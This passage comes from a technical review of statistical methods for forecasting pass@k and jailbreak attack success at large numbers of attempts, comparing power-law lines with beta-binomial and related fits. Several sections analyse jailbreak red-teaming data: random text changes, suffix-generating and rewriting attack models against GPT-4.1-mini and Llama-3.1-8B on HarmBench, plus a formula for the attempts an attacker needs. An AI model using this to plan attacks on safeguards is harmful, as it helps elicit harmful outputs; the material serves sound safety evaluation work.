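Putting the two ends of an interval for α into the anchored formula also gives a quick confidence interval for the forecast. With 128 tasks from the Beta(0.3, 3) distribution and 100 attempts each, their variance formula gives α a standard error of about 0.041, and the interval at k = 10,000 runs from about 88% to 94%. This is too narrow, because it treats the measured ASR@n as exact. A sample with unusually many unsolved requests raises the failure rate at the anchor and also lowers the fitted α, so the two errors reinforce each other. Allowing for both errors widens the interval to about 85% to 95%. A form (a) line through k = 1 and k = 100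 had a range of 88.6% to 96.1% under the same conditions, so in this example modelling the distribution reduces the bias but not the noise.

Feng and colleagues also turn the formula around to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate τ:

k ≈ n · ((1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ))^(1/α).

In the example, reaching 95% takes about 56,000 attempts by this formula and 58,000 in truth. The answer is very sensitive to α. With α = 0.4 instead of 0.3, it drops to about 12,000. (Their commentary has this backwards at one point, where a small α is said to mean that few attempts are needed.)

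### Using each task's own record

The formulas so far describe a population of tasks with the fitted distribution. To forecast pass@k on a particular benchmark, an evaluator can use each task's count a second time. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues fit a distribution to all the tasks, use it as the prior for each task, update it with that task's count, and average the resulting predictions over the benchmark.

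With a beta prior, the updated distribution of a task's success probability after c successes in n attempts is Beta(α + c, β + n − c). If the prior is Beta(0.3, 3) and n = 100, a task with no successes has a 75% chance of at least one success in 10,000 further attempts, and a task with one success has a 99.7% chance. The naive method would give the first task no chance. Verine and colleagues also propose a diagnostic, ΔPass, for judging when more sampling is likely to help, and they note that its meaning depends on how well the fitted prior approximates the true distribution.

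### What each method assumes about the hardest tasks

| Method | Data used in the fit | Where the power law must hold | Assumed distribution of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Aggregate curve | From the smallest k fitted | Power law near zero |
| Beta formula with a ceiling | Aggregate curve | Nowhere | Beta, plus impossible tasks |
| Binned rates | Observed rate for each task | Nowhere, if pass@k comes from the fit | Scaled beta or Kumaraswamy |
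| Beta-binomial | Count for each task | Nowhere | Beta |
| Anchored beta-binomial | Counts and the measured rate at n | From n onward | Beta, mainly to get α |

Every distribution-based method treats the data better than the straight line does, but assumes more about p. The straight line assumes a power law near zero but is compatible with any distribution of easy tasks. A beta distribution describes the easy and hard tasks with the same two parameters, so the easy tasks influence the forecast for the hard ones. If one of the 128 tasks in the example had 75 successes instead of 25, the fitted α would fall by about 0.013, a third of its standard error, even though the left tail would be unchanged.

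The fitted density also continues as p^(α−1) down to zero, including at values of p so small that the model would probably never succeed in n attempts. More attempts do not entirely correct a wrong choice of shape. Kazdan and colleagues show that, for a fixed benchmark, the forecast converges to the value given by the best-fitting beta distribution as the budget grows, and they note that this value may differ from the true pass@k.

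One way to loosen the assumption is to add a group of tasks with p exactly zero. Feng and colleagues, Verine and colleagues, and Kazdan and colleagues all describe this approach. The group's share of the tasks then plays the same role as Levi's ceiling.

Another way is to combine several beta distributions. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit a weighted mixture of one to four beta distributions to the counts. They choose the number using the Bayesian information criterion, which balances better fit against extra parameters. Unlike a single beta distribution, a mixture can reproduce a benchmark with a small group of much harder tasks, but only if there is enough evidence of that group in the counts. With five attempts at each of 3,600 science questions, they selected a single beta distribution for every model they tested. They then compute confidence intervals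 as if the chosen number of components were known, so the intervals leave out the possibility that the evaluator has missed a harder group.

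## Head-to-head tests of the two approaches

Three papers compare a distribution-based method with a simpler one. The simpler method is not the same in all three, so a reported improvement means little unless the reader knows which method it was measured against.

| Test | Data | Attempts per task | Quantity to predict | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues, real data | 128 MATH problems; 159 harmful requests | Up to 10,000 | Exponent b | Form (a) line |
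| Schaeffer and colleagues, synthetic data | Simulated tasks with a known exponent | Varied | Exponent b | Form (a) line |
| Kazdan and colleagues | MATH, CodeContests and attack data | Up to about 80 | Pass@k for k from 100 to 10,000 | Form (c) line |
| Feng and colleagues, main test | 159 harmful requests | 100 | ASR@1,000 | Observed rates taken at face value |
| Feng and colleagues, side test | The same requests | 100 or 200 | ASR@500 or ASR@1,000 | Form (a) line |

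### Recovering a known exponent

Schaeffer and colleagues tested estimates of the exponent b but did not forecast pass@k. They first estimated b for each model using all the attempts they had, which covered the Pythia models on MATH and attacks on commercial models. They made one estimate from a least-squares line in form (a) and another from a scaled Kumaraswamy distribution fitted to the tasks' success rates. The two estimates nearly agreed for the Pythia models but agreed less well for the attacks.

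Agreement at such a large budget is only weak evidence for either method. The line gives an average slope between k = 1 and k = 10,000, while the distribution gives the slope the curve approaches as k grows without limit. The two slopes can be close even while the curve is still bending. For the three beta distributions compared earlier, all with a true exponent of 0.3, lines of form (a) fitted up to k = 10,000 had exponents between 0.27 and 0.36.

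The synthetic test is more informative because the right answer is known. Schaeffer and colleagues generated data with a chosen exponent, kept only some of the tasks and some of the attempts at each, and measured the relative error of each estimate (the absolute error divided by the true b). The distributional estimate had about a tenth of the relative error of the line, which needed between 100 and 10,000 times as much sampling to match its accuracy.

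In theory, differences in b could produce a range like that. In form (a), the error in the local exponent shrinks roughly as k^(−b), so cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many attempts if b is 0.5, and about 10,000 times as many if b is 0.25.

The factor of ten should not be expected on every benchmark, because the line's error is mostly bias, while the distributional estimate's error is mostly noise, which shrinks as tasks are added. In the Beta(0.3, 3) example with 100 attempts per task, a form (a) line through k = 1 and k = 100 gives an exponent of 0.385, which is 28% too high regardless of the number of tasks. A beta-binomial fit has a standard error of 14% with 128 tasks, so its typical error is about half that of the line. The ratio reaches ten only with about 3,000 tasks, and most benchmarks with thousands of attempts per task have one or two hundred tasks.

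Schaeffer and colleagues add that their estimator does well even when the fitted distribution is of the wrong kind, but their test could not include the harder case in which the assumed tail is wrong. By their theorem, data with a true exponent must come from a distribution with a power-law left tail, and the families they fit also have such a tail.

### Attack data that stopped at the first success

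Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the agreement is weaker on the attack data because Hughes and colleagues sampled in batches of 60 and stopped after the first success or at 10,000 attempts. This stopping rule makes each request much less informative. If a request has p = 0.01, then 10,000 attempts give about 100 successes, and the observed rate is usually within about 10% of p. If sampling stops at the first success, after N attempts, the observed rate is 1/N. N averages 100, but a quarter of the time it is below 30, which makes the observed rate more than three times p. The average of 1/N is 0.047, nearly five times p. Batching reduces this bias, but if the record includes every attempt in the last batch, the average observed rate is still about 45% too high at p = 0.01 and three times p at p = 0.001.

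Such errors mostly do not ruin an estimate of the left tail. The observed rate 1/N is below x when the first 1/x attempts all fail, which happens for a share R(1/x) of requests. If R(k) falls as k^(−b), this share falls as x^b, just as the share of requests with p below x does. The tail of the observed rates therefore has the right exponent, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' description of the problem as a second-order correction.

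The aggregate curve is affected more. The estimator of Chen and colleagues requires the number of attempts to be fixed in advance. For a request whose only success came on attempt N, it estimates pass@k as k/N for every k up to N, which on average is far too high at small k. If the true curve is a power law with b = 0.3, the estimated failure rate is also about 22% too low at k = 1,000 but correct at k = 10,000. These errors flatten the curve, so a line fitted to it should have too small an exponent. This would explain why the two estimates diverge on the attack data but not on MATH.

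The curve is easy to correct by counting, at each k, the share of requests whose first success came within k attempts. This estimate is unbiased for any k up to 10,000, apart from small complications due to the batches. For the distribution, Schaeffer and colleagues propose a beta-negative binomial model, which describes the number of attempts needed for a success, with an adjustment for the cap. The beta-binomial likelihood already accounts for stopping at the first success and would give the same α and β, because the two likelihoods differ only by a constant for a given record.

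### Forecasts checked against 10,000 attempts

Kazdan and colleagues ran the test closest to what an evaluator needs. They used model attempts on MATH and CodeContests from Brown and colleagues and attack data from Hughes and colleagues, with three to six models for each dataset. They gave each method a small budget, used it to forecast pass@k at values of k between 100 and 10,000, and measured the mean squared error of the forecasts against estimates from all 10,000 attempts.

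The test compared three methods: a regression on the aggregate curve, the binned distribution of Schaeffer and colleagues, and a beta-binomial fit. The largest budget was 10,000 attempts, an average of about 78 for each of 128 tasks. For the regression and the binned fit, the evaluators shuffled each task's attempts and used the same number from every task. For the beta-binomial fit, they used the sampling rule described in the previous section, which assigns more attempts to tasks with few successes.

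The beta-binomial forecasts had the lowest error at virtually every budget and every k. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives', so their typical error was about a third as large. The binned fit consistently underestimated success at large k. The regression did particularly badly. Kazdan and colleagues plot the errors at each budget as heat maps and curves, and give no more exact figures in the text.

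The paper's stated aim is to forecast from 1 to 100 attempts per task, but it describes total budgets of 10 to 10,000 attempts. With 128 tasks, a budget of 10 leaves most tasks with no attempts. A regression needs at least two points on the curve, and therefore two attempts per task, or 256 in total, so results from smaller budgets don't show whether curve fitting works.

The reference values are also noisy at the largest k. At k = 10,000, the estimate from 10,000 attempts is the share of tasks solved at least once. For 128 tasks from the Beta(0.3, 3) distribution, this share has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points even with the tasks held fixed. Even a method that used the exact p for every task would show an error of that size, so differences of less than a percentage point between methods mean little at this k.

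The attack results are also uncertain because two papers may describe the same data in conflicting ways. Kazdan and colleagues report 10,000 attempts at each request from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the data of Hughes and colleagues as requests from HarmBench, a different set, with sampling that stopped after a success. If both papers used the same records, most requests had far fewer than 10,000 attempts, and the reference curve for the attacks may have the distortions described above. The results on MATH and CodeContests do not have this problem.

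### Which regression lost

The comparison has a more serious weakness in its choice of regression. Kazdan and colleagues print form (c), while Brown and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues used form (a). The results confirm that the forecasts came from the printed equation, because many of them were above 1 and form (a) cannot produce a value above 1.

Kazdan and colleagues clipped forecasts above 1 to 1. This means predicting that the model will solve every problem, which an evaluator could do without any data. The error then equals the true failure rate.

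Form (a) would have been much harder to beat. The table uses the two beta benchmarks from earlier. It extends lines through the exact values at k = 10 and k = 100 to k = 10,000.

| | Pass@1 = 9% | Pass@1 = 0.27% |
|---|---|---|
| True pass@10,000 | 91.5% | 74% |
| Form (c), clipped at 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Form (a) | 93.3% | 68% |
| Squared error of form (c) divided by that of form (a) | About 20 | About 15 |

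Switching from form (c) to form (a) cuts the squared error by more than the factor of ten that Kazdan and colleagues report for their best cases. Form (a) would not necessarily have beaten the beta-binomial fit, which would have almost no error on either benchmark in the table with enough tasks, because both benchmarks follow beta distributions exactly. But the published margin over regression does not measure how much the beta-binomial fit improves on the regression that Brown and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues used.

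Clipping may also have changed the ranking. Kazdan and colleagues write that the binned fit did better than the unclipped regression, but they don't say that it did better than the clipped one.

The sampling rule is a smaller source of unfairness. The beta-binomial method received the same total number of attempts as the others, but its sampling rule determined where they went, so a lower error could come from the estimator, the sampling or both. The paper reports that the benefit of the sampling was hard to isolate in the real data, and it uses simulations instead. The estimator therefore probably accounts for most of the advantage on MATH and CodeContests.

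In the simulations, the rule helped most when a benchmark had many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. In one simulated benchmark, a single task had p = 0.0001 and all the others had p between 0.1 and 0.3. With 100 tasks and 10,000 attempts, getting one success on each easy task would take about 540 attempts, leaving up to about 9,400 for the hard task, compared with 100 under equal allocation.

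Another simulation used the earlier benchmark in which half the tasks are impossible, with 100 tasks and a target of k = 1,000. With equal allocation, the beta-binomial forecast was too high and improved slowly as the budget grew, because the fit could not separate impossible tasks from hard but solvable ones. With the sampling rule, the forecast quickly approached the true value of 50%. When most tasks were hard, the rule made little difference because it spread the attempts almost evenly.

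All of these simulations compare sampling methods using the beta-binomial fit, and none includes a regression. A fair test of the estimators would give form (a) and the beta-binomial fit the same attempts, equally divided, but Kazdan and colleagues did not run one.

### Attack success after 1,000 attempts

Feng and colleagues come closer to such a test, using new data they collected for it. They ran three attacks on the 159 HarmBench requests: random changes to the text, as in Hughes and colleagues' work; ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes that break down refusals; and Jailbreak-R1, a model that rewrites the request. The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Two automatic judges decided whether a response was harmful, one a classifier trained for HarmBench and the other GPT-4.1-mini with grading instructions. There were therefore twelve combinations of attack, target and judge.

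They made 10,000 attempts at every request, with no stopping rule, and forecast only up to k = 1,000. Their reference values are therefore much more precise than those for k = 10,000 in the test by Kazdan and colleagues. For each forecast, they drew 100 of the 10,000 attempts per request, and repeated this five times.

SABER, the anchored beta-binomial forecast, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the twelve individual errors average 1.66.) In a separate analysis of the same setting in the same paper, the errors were 1.8 and 9.4, so the baseline's error was roughly five to seven times SABER's.

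This baseline is the naive forecast from the previous section, not a curve fit. It assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. A request with at least one success has an observed rate of 0.01 or more, so the baseline treats it as practically certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts. The forecast of ASR@1,000 is therefore almost exactly the measured ASR@100. Its 12-point error is the average rise in attack success rate between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and any method that extends the curve upwards by a sensible amount will beat it.

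The average for SABER also hides a lot of variation, as five of the twelve combinations show.

| Attack, target, judge | True ASR@1,000 | Baseline | SABER | True failure rate | SABER's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text changes, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT judge | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% | 11.4% | 17.5% |
| Text changes, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench judge | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% | 7.4% | 10.6% |
| Text changes, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT judge | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 12.0% | 11.1% |
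| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench judge | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% | 24.8% | 25.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench judge | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

SABER underestimated attack success in nine of the twelve combinations and overestimated it in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is the dangerous direction for a safety test, but have not found its cause. The errors also look larger when expressed as attack failure rates. In the last row, the forecast of attack success is only 2.3 points too low, but the forecast share of requests still resisted is almost three times the true share.

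The largest errors came from text changes against GPT-4.1-mini. This pairing also did worst in a separate test that forecast ASR@200 from an average of 50 attempts per request, with the number varying between requests. Those forecasts were 5.0 and 5.8 points too low under the two judges, although the target was only four times the average budget. Errors that keep the same sign across budgets suggest that the assumed distribution has the wrong shape, rather than chance in sampling. The beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the twelve combinations. The three that did not pass cleanly included this pairing under the GPT judge, the combination with the largest error of all.

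The main figures slightly understate the error of a single forecast because Feng and colleagues averaged the five forecasts before comparing them with the truth. Including the spread between runs brings the typical error to about 1.9 points. Switching judges while keeping the same attack and target had a larger effect, moving the true ASR@1,000 by 4.1 points on average and by nearly 10 for text changes against Llama-3.1-8B.

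Cutting the budget did surprisingly little harm. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the average error was around 2.2 points, whether the evaluators spent them on 40 requests, 80 or all 159. With about 800, it was between 3.0 and 3.5. (The paper labels these totals 80,000 and 8,000, but its own numbers of requests and attempts multiply to a tenth of that.)

Feng and colleagues did include a form (a) line, which they call SABER-Fit and credit to Hughes and colleagues. They compared it with the anchored and plug-in forecasts when extrapolating from 100 attempts to 500 and from 200 to 1,000. The anchored forecast had the lowest average error in both cases. Of the tests described here, this is the only one that compares form (a) with a distribution-based forecast of the success rate itself. It covers only a fivefold extrapolation, and the paper charts the result without stating the margin.

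The fitted beta distributions allow a rough estimate of the error that curvature causes in a form (a) line. Feng and colleagues list α and β for each of the twelve combinations, and these determine the exact curve that each distribution implies. A form (a) line drawn through k = 10 and k = 100 on each curve and extended to k = 1,000 is off by about half a percentage point on average and 1.3 points at most. Real measurements would add noise, and real curves do not follow the beta distribution exactly, but the line's error would probably still have been much closer to SABER's 1.7 points than to the baseline's 12.

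The earlier test by Hughes and colleagues allows a looser comparison, also over a tenfold extrapolation. Their form (a) forecasts for text attacks, from 1,000 attempts to 10,000, were off by 4.4 points on average. SABER's forecasts for text changes alone, from 100 attempts to 1,000, were off by 2.8 points. SABER had the smaller error with a tenth of the attempts, but it was tested on different models and at a different part of the curve, so the difference may be due as much to the targets as to the method.

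### When the budget is larger

All the forecasting tests that favour distributions start from at most 200 attempts per task. Kazdan and colleagues concede that power-law fits may be more viable with many more samples, and exact curves support this, at least when the target is a fixed multiple of the budget. The next table shows form (a) lines extended by a factor of ten on two earlier benchmarks, Beta(0.3, 3) and the mixture in which 10% of the tasks are much harder than the rest.

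| Line through | Target k | Forecast failure rate too low by, Beta(0.3, 3) | Forecast failure rate too low by, hard minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 | 1,000 | 8% | 33% |
| 100 and 1,000 | 10,000 | 5% | 13% |
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 100,000 | 2% | 3% |

Unlike the bias, sampling noise grows relative to the failure rate as attempts per task increase, because fewer tasks remain unsolved. On 128 tasks from the Beta(0.3, 3) distribution, the measured failure rate at the right-hand end of the curve has a relative standard error of about 7% with 100 attempts per task and 13% with 10,000. The bias that a better model of the distribution could remove is about as large as the noise at 100 attempts, but much smaller than the noise at 10,000. At 10,000 attempts, an evaluator would gain more from adding tasks than from replacing the fitted line with such a model.

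## What a fixed number of attempts per task cannot determine

Adding tasks reduces the noise in a forecast but cannot remove all of the uncertainty. Singh and Singh prove that with n attempts per task, even infinitely many tasks determine pass@k only up to k = n. For larger k, different distributions of the success probability p can produce exactly the same test results but different values of pass@k. There is no unbiased estimator for k > n, and the theorem also rules out a slightly biased one whose error disappears as tasks are added, unless the forecaster assumes something about the distribution.

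### Two benchmarks with identical counts

Two benchmarks can have the same expected results at three attempts per task but different failure rates at more attempts. Suppose that on the first benchmark p, the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the second, half the tasks have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789. With three attempts per task, both benchmarks have the same expected counts: a quarter of the tasks have zero successes, a quarter have one, a quarter have two and a quarter have three. After ten attempts, the expected share of tasks with no success is 9.1% on the first benchmark and 4.7% on the second. After 100 attempts, it is 1% on the first and practically zero on the second.

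The counts match because the two distributions have the same first three moments. The first moment is the average of p over tasks, the second is the average of p², and so on. The first three are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 on both benchmarks. The fourth is 0.2 on one and 0.194 on the other, but this difference can't be detected with three attempts per task.

The general argument goes like this:

1. For a task with success probability p, the chance of c successes in n attempts is a polynomial in p with no power above p^n. With three attempts, for example, the chance of no successes is 1 − 3p + 3p² − p³.
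2. Averaging over tasks turns each power of p into a moment. The expected share of tasks with each count therefore depends only on the first n moments.
3. Two distributions with the same first n moments give the same expected shares. Adding tasks measures those shares more precisely but cannot separate the two distributions.
4. The failure rate R(k) is the average of (1 − p)^k, which involves the first k moments. If k is larger than n, some of these are missing from the counts.
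5. The first n moments limit what the missing ones can be, but usually leave them some freedom, and R(k) varies with them.

The last step has exceptions. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) describes a large set of coins, each flipped twice, in which the four possible outcomes are equally common. The average probability of heads must then be 1/2, and if that probability varied between coins, more of the pairs would match. Every coin is therefore fair, so two flips per coin are enough to determine the distribution of results for any number of flips.

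Singh and Singh's main example uses 64 attempts per task. They compare the evenly spread benchmark with one whose tasks have only 33 different values of p, chosen by a standard rule for numerical integration so that the first 64 moments agree. The smallest value is about 0.0013, and about 0.33% of the tasks have it.

| k | R(k), p spread evenly | R(k), 33 values of p |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.54% | 1.54% |
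| 1,000 | 0.100% | 0.092% |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.007% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.0000008% |

The first failure rate is 1/(k + 1), a power law for large k. The second eventually falls exponentially, because every task has at least a 0.0013 chance of success per attempt. The two rates are still close at k = 1,000, so in this example the ambiguity has little effect on an extrapolation to that point. At k = 10,000, the first is about 12,000 times the second.

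Psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed. In *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing*, Lord (1967) wanted to recover the distribution of ability in a population from scores on an n-question test, partly to predict scores on a longer test. Lord noted that scores from even infinitely many examinees would determine only the first n moments of that distribution. Tian and colleagues later considered a population of coins, each flipped n times, and showed that no method of estimating the distribution of their probabilities of heads can guarantee an average error below 1/(4n). They measured error as the average distance probability has to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one.

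That measure gives too little weight to errors that matter for pass@k. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks have p = 0.001 and an estimate puts them at zero, the error is only 0.0001, far below the floor of 0.0025 for 100 attempts. But that estimate makes the forecast failure rate at k = 10,000 ten percentage points too high.

### Where a fitted tail comes from

Any forecast beyond k = n needs moments that the counts don't determine, so it has to assume them. Once an evaluator has fitted the two parameters of a beta distribution, every later moment follows from a formula. By the converse theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues, extending a form (b) line to every larger k assumes that the density of p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. In both cases the left tail comes from the model rather than from the counts.

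*Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) describes choosing a parametric density, such as the beta, as a common way to make the answer unique. The number of attempts also limits more flexible models. Tironi and colleagues point out that a mixture of H beta distributions has 3H − 1 free parameters, so five attempts per task can support at most two components, regardless of the number of tasks.

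The counts can still show that a model is wrong. With 100 attempts per task, a beta distribution has to match 100 moments with only two parameters. But a good fit to all 100 would not test the higher moments, which the forecast also depends on.

Lord's own solution was to assume that the distribution is smooth. Two smooth distributions with the same first n moments should both lie close to the same polynomial of degree n, and so close to each other. This is reasonable for test scores, but it does not settle the exponent of a left tail. Singh and Singh take the density 2p and add a tiny wave that leaves the first n moments unchanged. For n = 64, the wave's height can be at most 1/4,290 in their construction, too small to see on a plot, yet it changes the exponent from 2 to 1. (In this example the change matters only once failures are extremely rare. At k = 10,000 the two failure rates are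 about 2 and 3.5 in 100 million. At k = 1,000,000 they differ by a factor of more than 100.)

Fixing the exponent does not remove the ambiguity either. Another of their pairs has identical counts at n = 64 and the same exponent of 1, but one failure rate is eventually five times the other.

### Bounds for four real sets of tasks

How much this matters depends on how far the failure rate can vary without changing the counts. Singh and Singh calculate this range exactly. For an even n, the highest failure rate comes from a distribution with some tasks at p = 0 and the rest at n/2 other values. The lowest comes from a similar distribution with some tasks at p = 1 instead of p = 0.

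For the evenly spread benchmark with n = 64, the possible failure rates at k = 1,000 range from 0.091% to 0.111%, and the true value is 0.100%. At k = 10,000, they range from almost zero to 0.092%, and the true value is 0.010%. The upper end is this high because the counts are compatible with up to 0.092% of the tasks being impossible.

They then applied the method to the 10,000-attempt data of Brown and colleagues, treating each task's observed success rate as its true p. They worked out the counts that infinitely many such tasks would give with 16 or 64 attempts each, then computed every failure rate at k = 1,000 compatible with those counts.

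| Model and benchmark | R(1,000) from observed rates | Range from n = 16 | Range from n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.73% | 0.092% to 16.8% | 6.63% to 6.83% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.14% | 0.003% to 7.55% | 3.08% to 3.19% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.214% | 0.214% to 0.476% | 0.214% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts per task, the counts for Llama-3-8B on MATH are compatible with a pass@1,000 anywhere from 83.2% to 99.9%. For the 70B model, the highest possible failure rate is about 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, both MATH ranges shrink to about 3% of their value, and the other two are too narrow to show in the table.

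GSM8K is nearly determined because its one hard task has an observed success rate of 0.0013, while all the others are above 0.2. A task with p above 0.2 has less than one chance in a million of failing 64 times in a row, so in a large population of such tasks, nearly all those with no successes would be copies of the hard one, as would nearly all those with exactly one success. The number of tasks with one success divided by the number with none would be about 0.083, and dividing that by 64 gives p = 0.0013. The numbers of tasks with two or more successes, after allowing for the easy tasks, would show whether the hard tasks share one value of p, much as matching pairs do for the coins. On MATH, the failures come from many tasks with different values of p, which are harder to separate.

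The presence of tasks with p between 1/k and 1/n is not a reliable quick test for whether extrapolation is ambiguous, even though these tasks affect failure at the target k and have little effect on the counts. On GSM8K, all of the failure comes from a task in that band, yet the range is the narrowest of the four. Singh and Singh also built five artificial benchmarks with the same hard tasks and the same failure rate at k = 1,000, changing only the 119 easy tasks. The relative width of the range varied by a factor of 28 at n = 16 and by more than 10^16 at n = 64. So even tasks that the model practically always solves by k = 1,000 affect how well the counts determine the hard ones.

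### The beta-binomial forecast on the same tasks

Singh and Singh also fitted a beta-binomial model to the counts at n = 64 and compared its forecasts with a reference. For this comparison, they adjusted the observed rates with the Jeffreys method, which adds half a success and half a failure to each task's record, and calculated a 95% range for the reference.

| Model and benchmark | Reference R(1,000), median and 95% range | Beta-binomial forecast | Forecast divided by median |
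|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.56% (5.96% to 7.12%) | 8.73% | 1.33 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.04% (2.68% to 3.37%) | 4.34% | 1.43 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.210% (0.090% to 0.380%) | 0.001% | 0.005 |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% | 1.06 |

On MATH, the beta forecasts overpredict failure by a third or more. They lie well outside the ranges consistent with the n = 64 counts, so those counts alone would be enough to reject them. The observed rates are treated slightly differently, but this difference is much too small to explain the gap. The beta fit is the closest match to 64 moments that two parameters can give.

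The GSM8K forecast is more than 85 times smaller than even the lower end of the reference range. A single beta distribution cannot represent the one hard task, so the 126 easy tasks determine the fit. In pass@1,000, however, the forecast is 99.999% and the reference is 99.79%, an error of about 0.2 percentage points. The MATH errors are much smaller as ratios but larger in pass@1,000, at 2.2 and 1.3 points. The GSM8K error therefore matters mainly to users who care about the last unsolved task rather than the benchmark score.

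### Tasks that never succeeded

How accurate the CodeContests forecast looks depends on how the 87 tasks that Llama-3-70B never solved are treated. If these tasks are impossible, the forecast is only one point above the reference of 71.3%. Under the Jeffreys adjustment, it is about four points too high and outside the 95% range. Singh and Singh conclude that the forecast appears successful partly because of how the unsolved tasks are treated.

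The more favourable assessment seems more accurate here. Because k = 1,000 is well within the 10,000 attempts per task, Chen and colleagues' estimator is unbiased and needs no assumption about the 87 tasks with no successes. It counts each of them as a failure, so its estimate must also be close to 71%.

The Jeffreys adjustment also estimates each task's success rate without using the results from other tasks. If all 87 tasks had the p of about 1 in 20,000 that it gives them, we would expect about 56 other tasks with the same rate to have been solved at least once. Only 53 tasks were solved at all, and many of those must have much higher success rates, because the model's pass@16 is already 16%. Most of the 87 tasks are therefore probably harder than the adjustment implies. This argument would not help much for a target well above 10,000, where the answer would again depend on the assumption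 about tasks with no successes.

### What the theorem and the bounds leave out

The theorem applies to tasks drawn from a population, with the results pooled into one distribution of counts. On a fixed benchmark, as Singh and Singh state, the evaluator knows which task produced which count and can in principle estimate each task's p from its own attempts. This helps little in practice, because a task with no successes in 64 attempts could have any p from zero to about 0.05, and attempts at other tasks do not narrow this range without a model that connects the tasks.

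The ranges in the table also assume that the evaluator knows the distribution of counts exactly, which would require infinitely many tasks. A real test with 127 GSM8K tasks would probably have a single task with no successes, and no evaluator could deduce p = 0.0013 from that. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that the higher moments become too noisy to use once the number of attempts exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of tasks. Their result leaves out a constant factor, but the natural logarithm of 128 is only about 5, so an evaluator with 128 tasks should not expect 64 usable moments or ranges as narrow as those at n = 64.

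Lord saw the same difficulty in school tests. Even with 20,000 pupils, two clearly different distributions of ability sometimes fitted the scores. But they predicted similar scores, so Lord thought the choice between them might make little practical difference.

Singh and Singh give one interval that is valid for a finite number of tasks. R(k) is at most R(n) and at least R(n)^(k/n), which is its value if every task has the same p. Combining these limits with a 95% interval for R(n) gives an interval for R(k), but a very wide one. In simulations of Llama-3-8B on 128 MATH tasks with 16 attempts each, the typical interval for failure at k = 1,000 ran from practically zero to 42%. The method uses only the share of tasks with no successes, so one that uses each task's success count could narrow the interval. Singh and Singh outline such a method but have not implemented it.

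Finally, the four data sets were hand-picked, so they show that the ambiguity can be negligible or enormous, but not how often each happens.

### Trust from held-out predictions

A forecaster can accept the theorem and still defend the beta distribution by pointing to how well it has predicted. If forecasts from a few attempts repeatedly match held-out results, the assumed tail is probably about right for tasks of that kind. Singh and Singh accept this kind of evidence, as long as nobody claims to have learned the tail from the counts.

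Kazdan and colleagues' comparison with 10,000 attempts per task is one such test. Tironi and colleagues ran another on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 attempts per task. They fitted beta mixtures to five attempts and forecast pass@60. The average error was 4.6 percentage points on one collection of mathematics benchmarks, 3.8 on another and 1.6 on a set of 3,600 science questions. Using the observed rates directly gave errors of 12.3, 8.8 and 17.9 points, respectively.

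Five attempts per task are not enough on their own to pin down the failure rate at k = 60. On a benchmark with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, the counts would be consistent with any failure rate from 0.02% to 8.3%, even with unlimited tasks. The science forecasts had an average error of 1.6 points, so the assumed shape probably added useful information.

A record like this covers only the values of k that someone has checked. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 attempts cannot measure success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000, which limits how far they can test any forecast. A method that predicts pass@10,000 well may still fail at a million. The record also applies to a new benchmark only if that benchmark resembles the old ones near p = 0. A forecaster whose record came from benchmarks like MATH would have had no reason to expect the one hard task in GSM8K.

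## Making a forecast, or judging a published one

A new benchmark has no record of held-out predictions, so the evaluator has to judge a line from the attempts already made. This procedure needs little more than a calculator:

1. Keep the number of successes and attempts for every task. Tasks with one or two successes are the best evidence about tasks with none, and a few points on the aggregate curve don't reveal how many there are.
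2. Compute the local exponent between neighbouring points and see whether it has stopped changing. A straight line assumes that it has.
3. Refit after dropping the smallest values of k. If the forecast moves a lot, the points furthest from the target were setting the slope.
4. Fit both form (a) and form (b). A wide gap between their forecasts means that failures were still common in the measured range, so the data stop too early.
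5. Fit a distribution to the counts as well, and compare it with the measured points before using its forecast.
6. Get the sampling error by resampling tasks and repeating the whole fit, because the standard error from regression software is too small.
7. Count disagreement between methods as part of the uncertainty. Resampling repeats whatever assumption the method makes, so it can't show that the assumption is wrong.

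### A worked table

Suppose a model attempts each of 200 tasks 100 times. It never solves 41 of the tasks and solves 5 of them exactly once. An evaluator wants to forecast the failure rate at k = 1,000 and k = 10,000.

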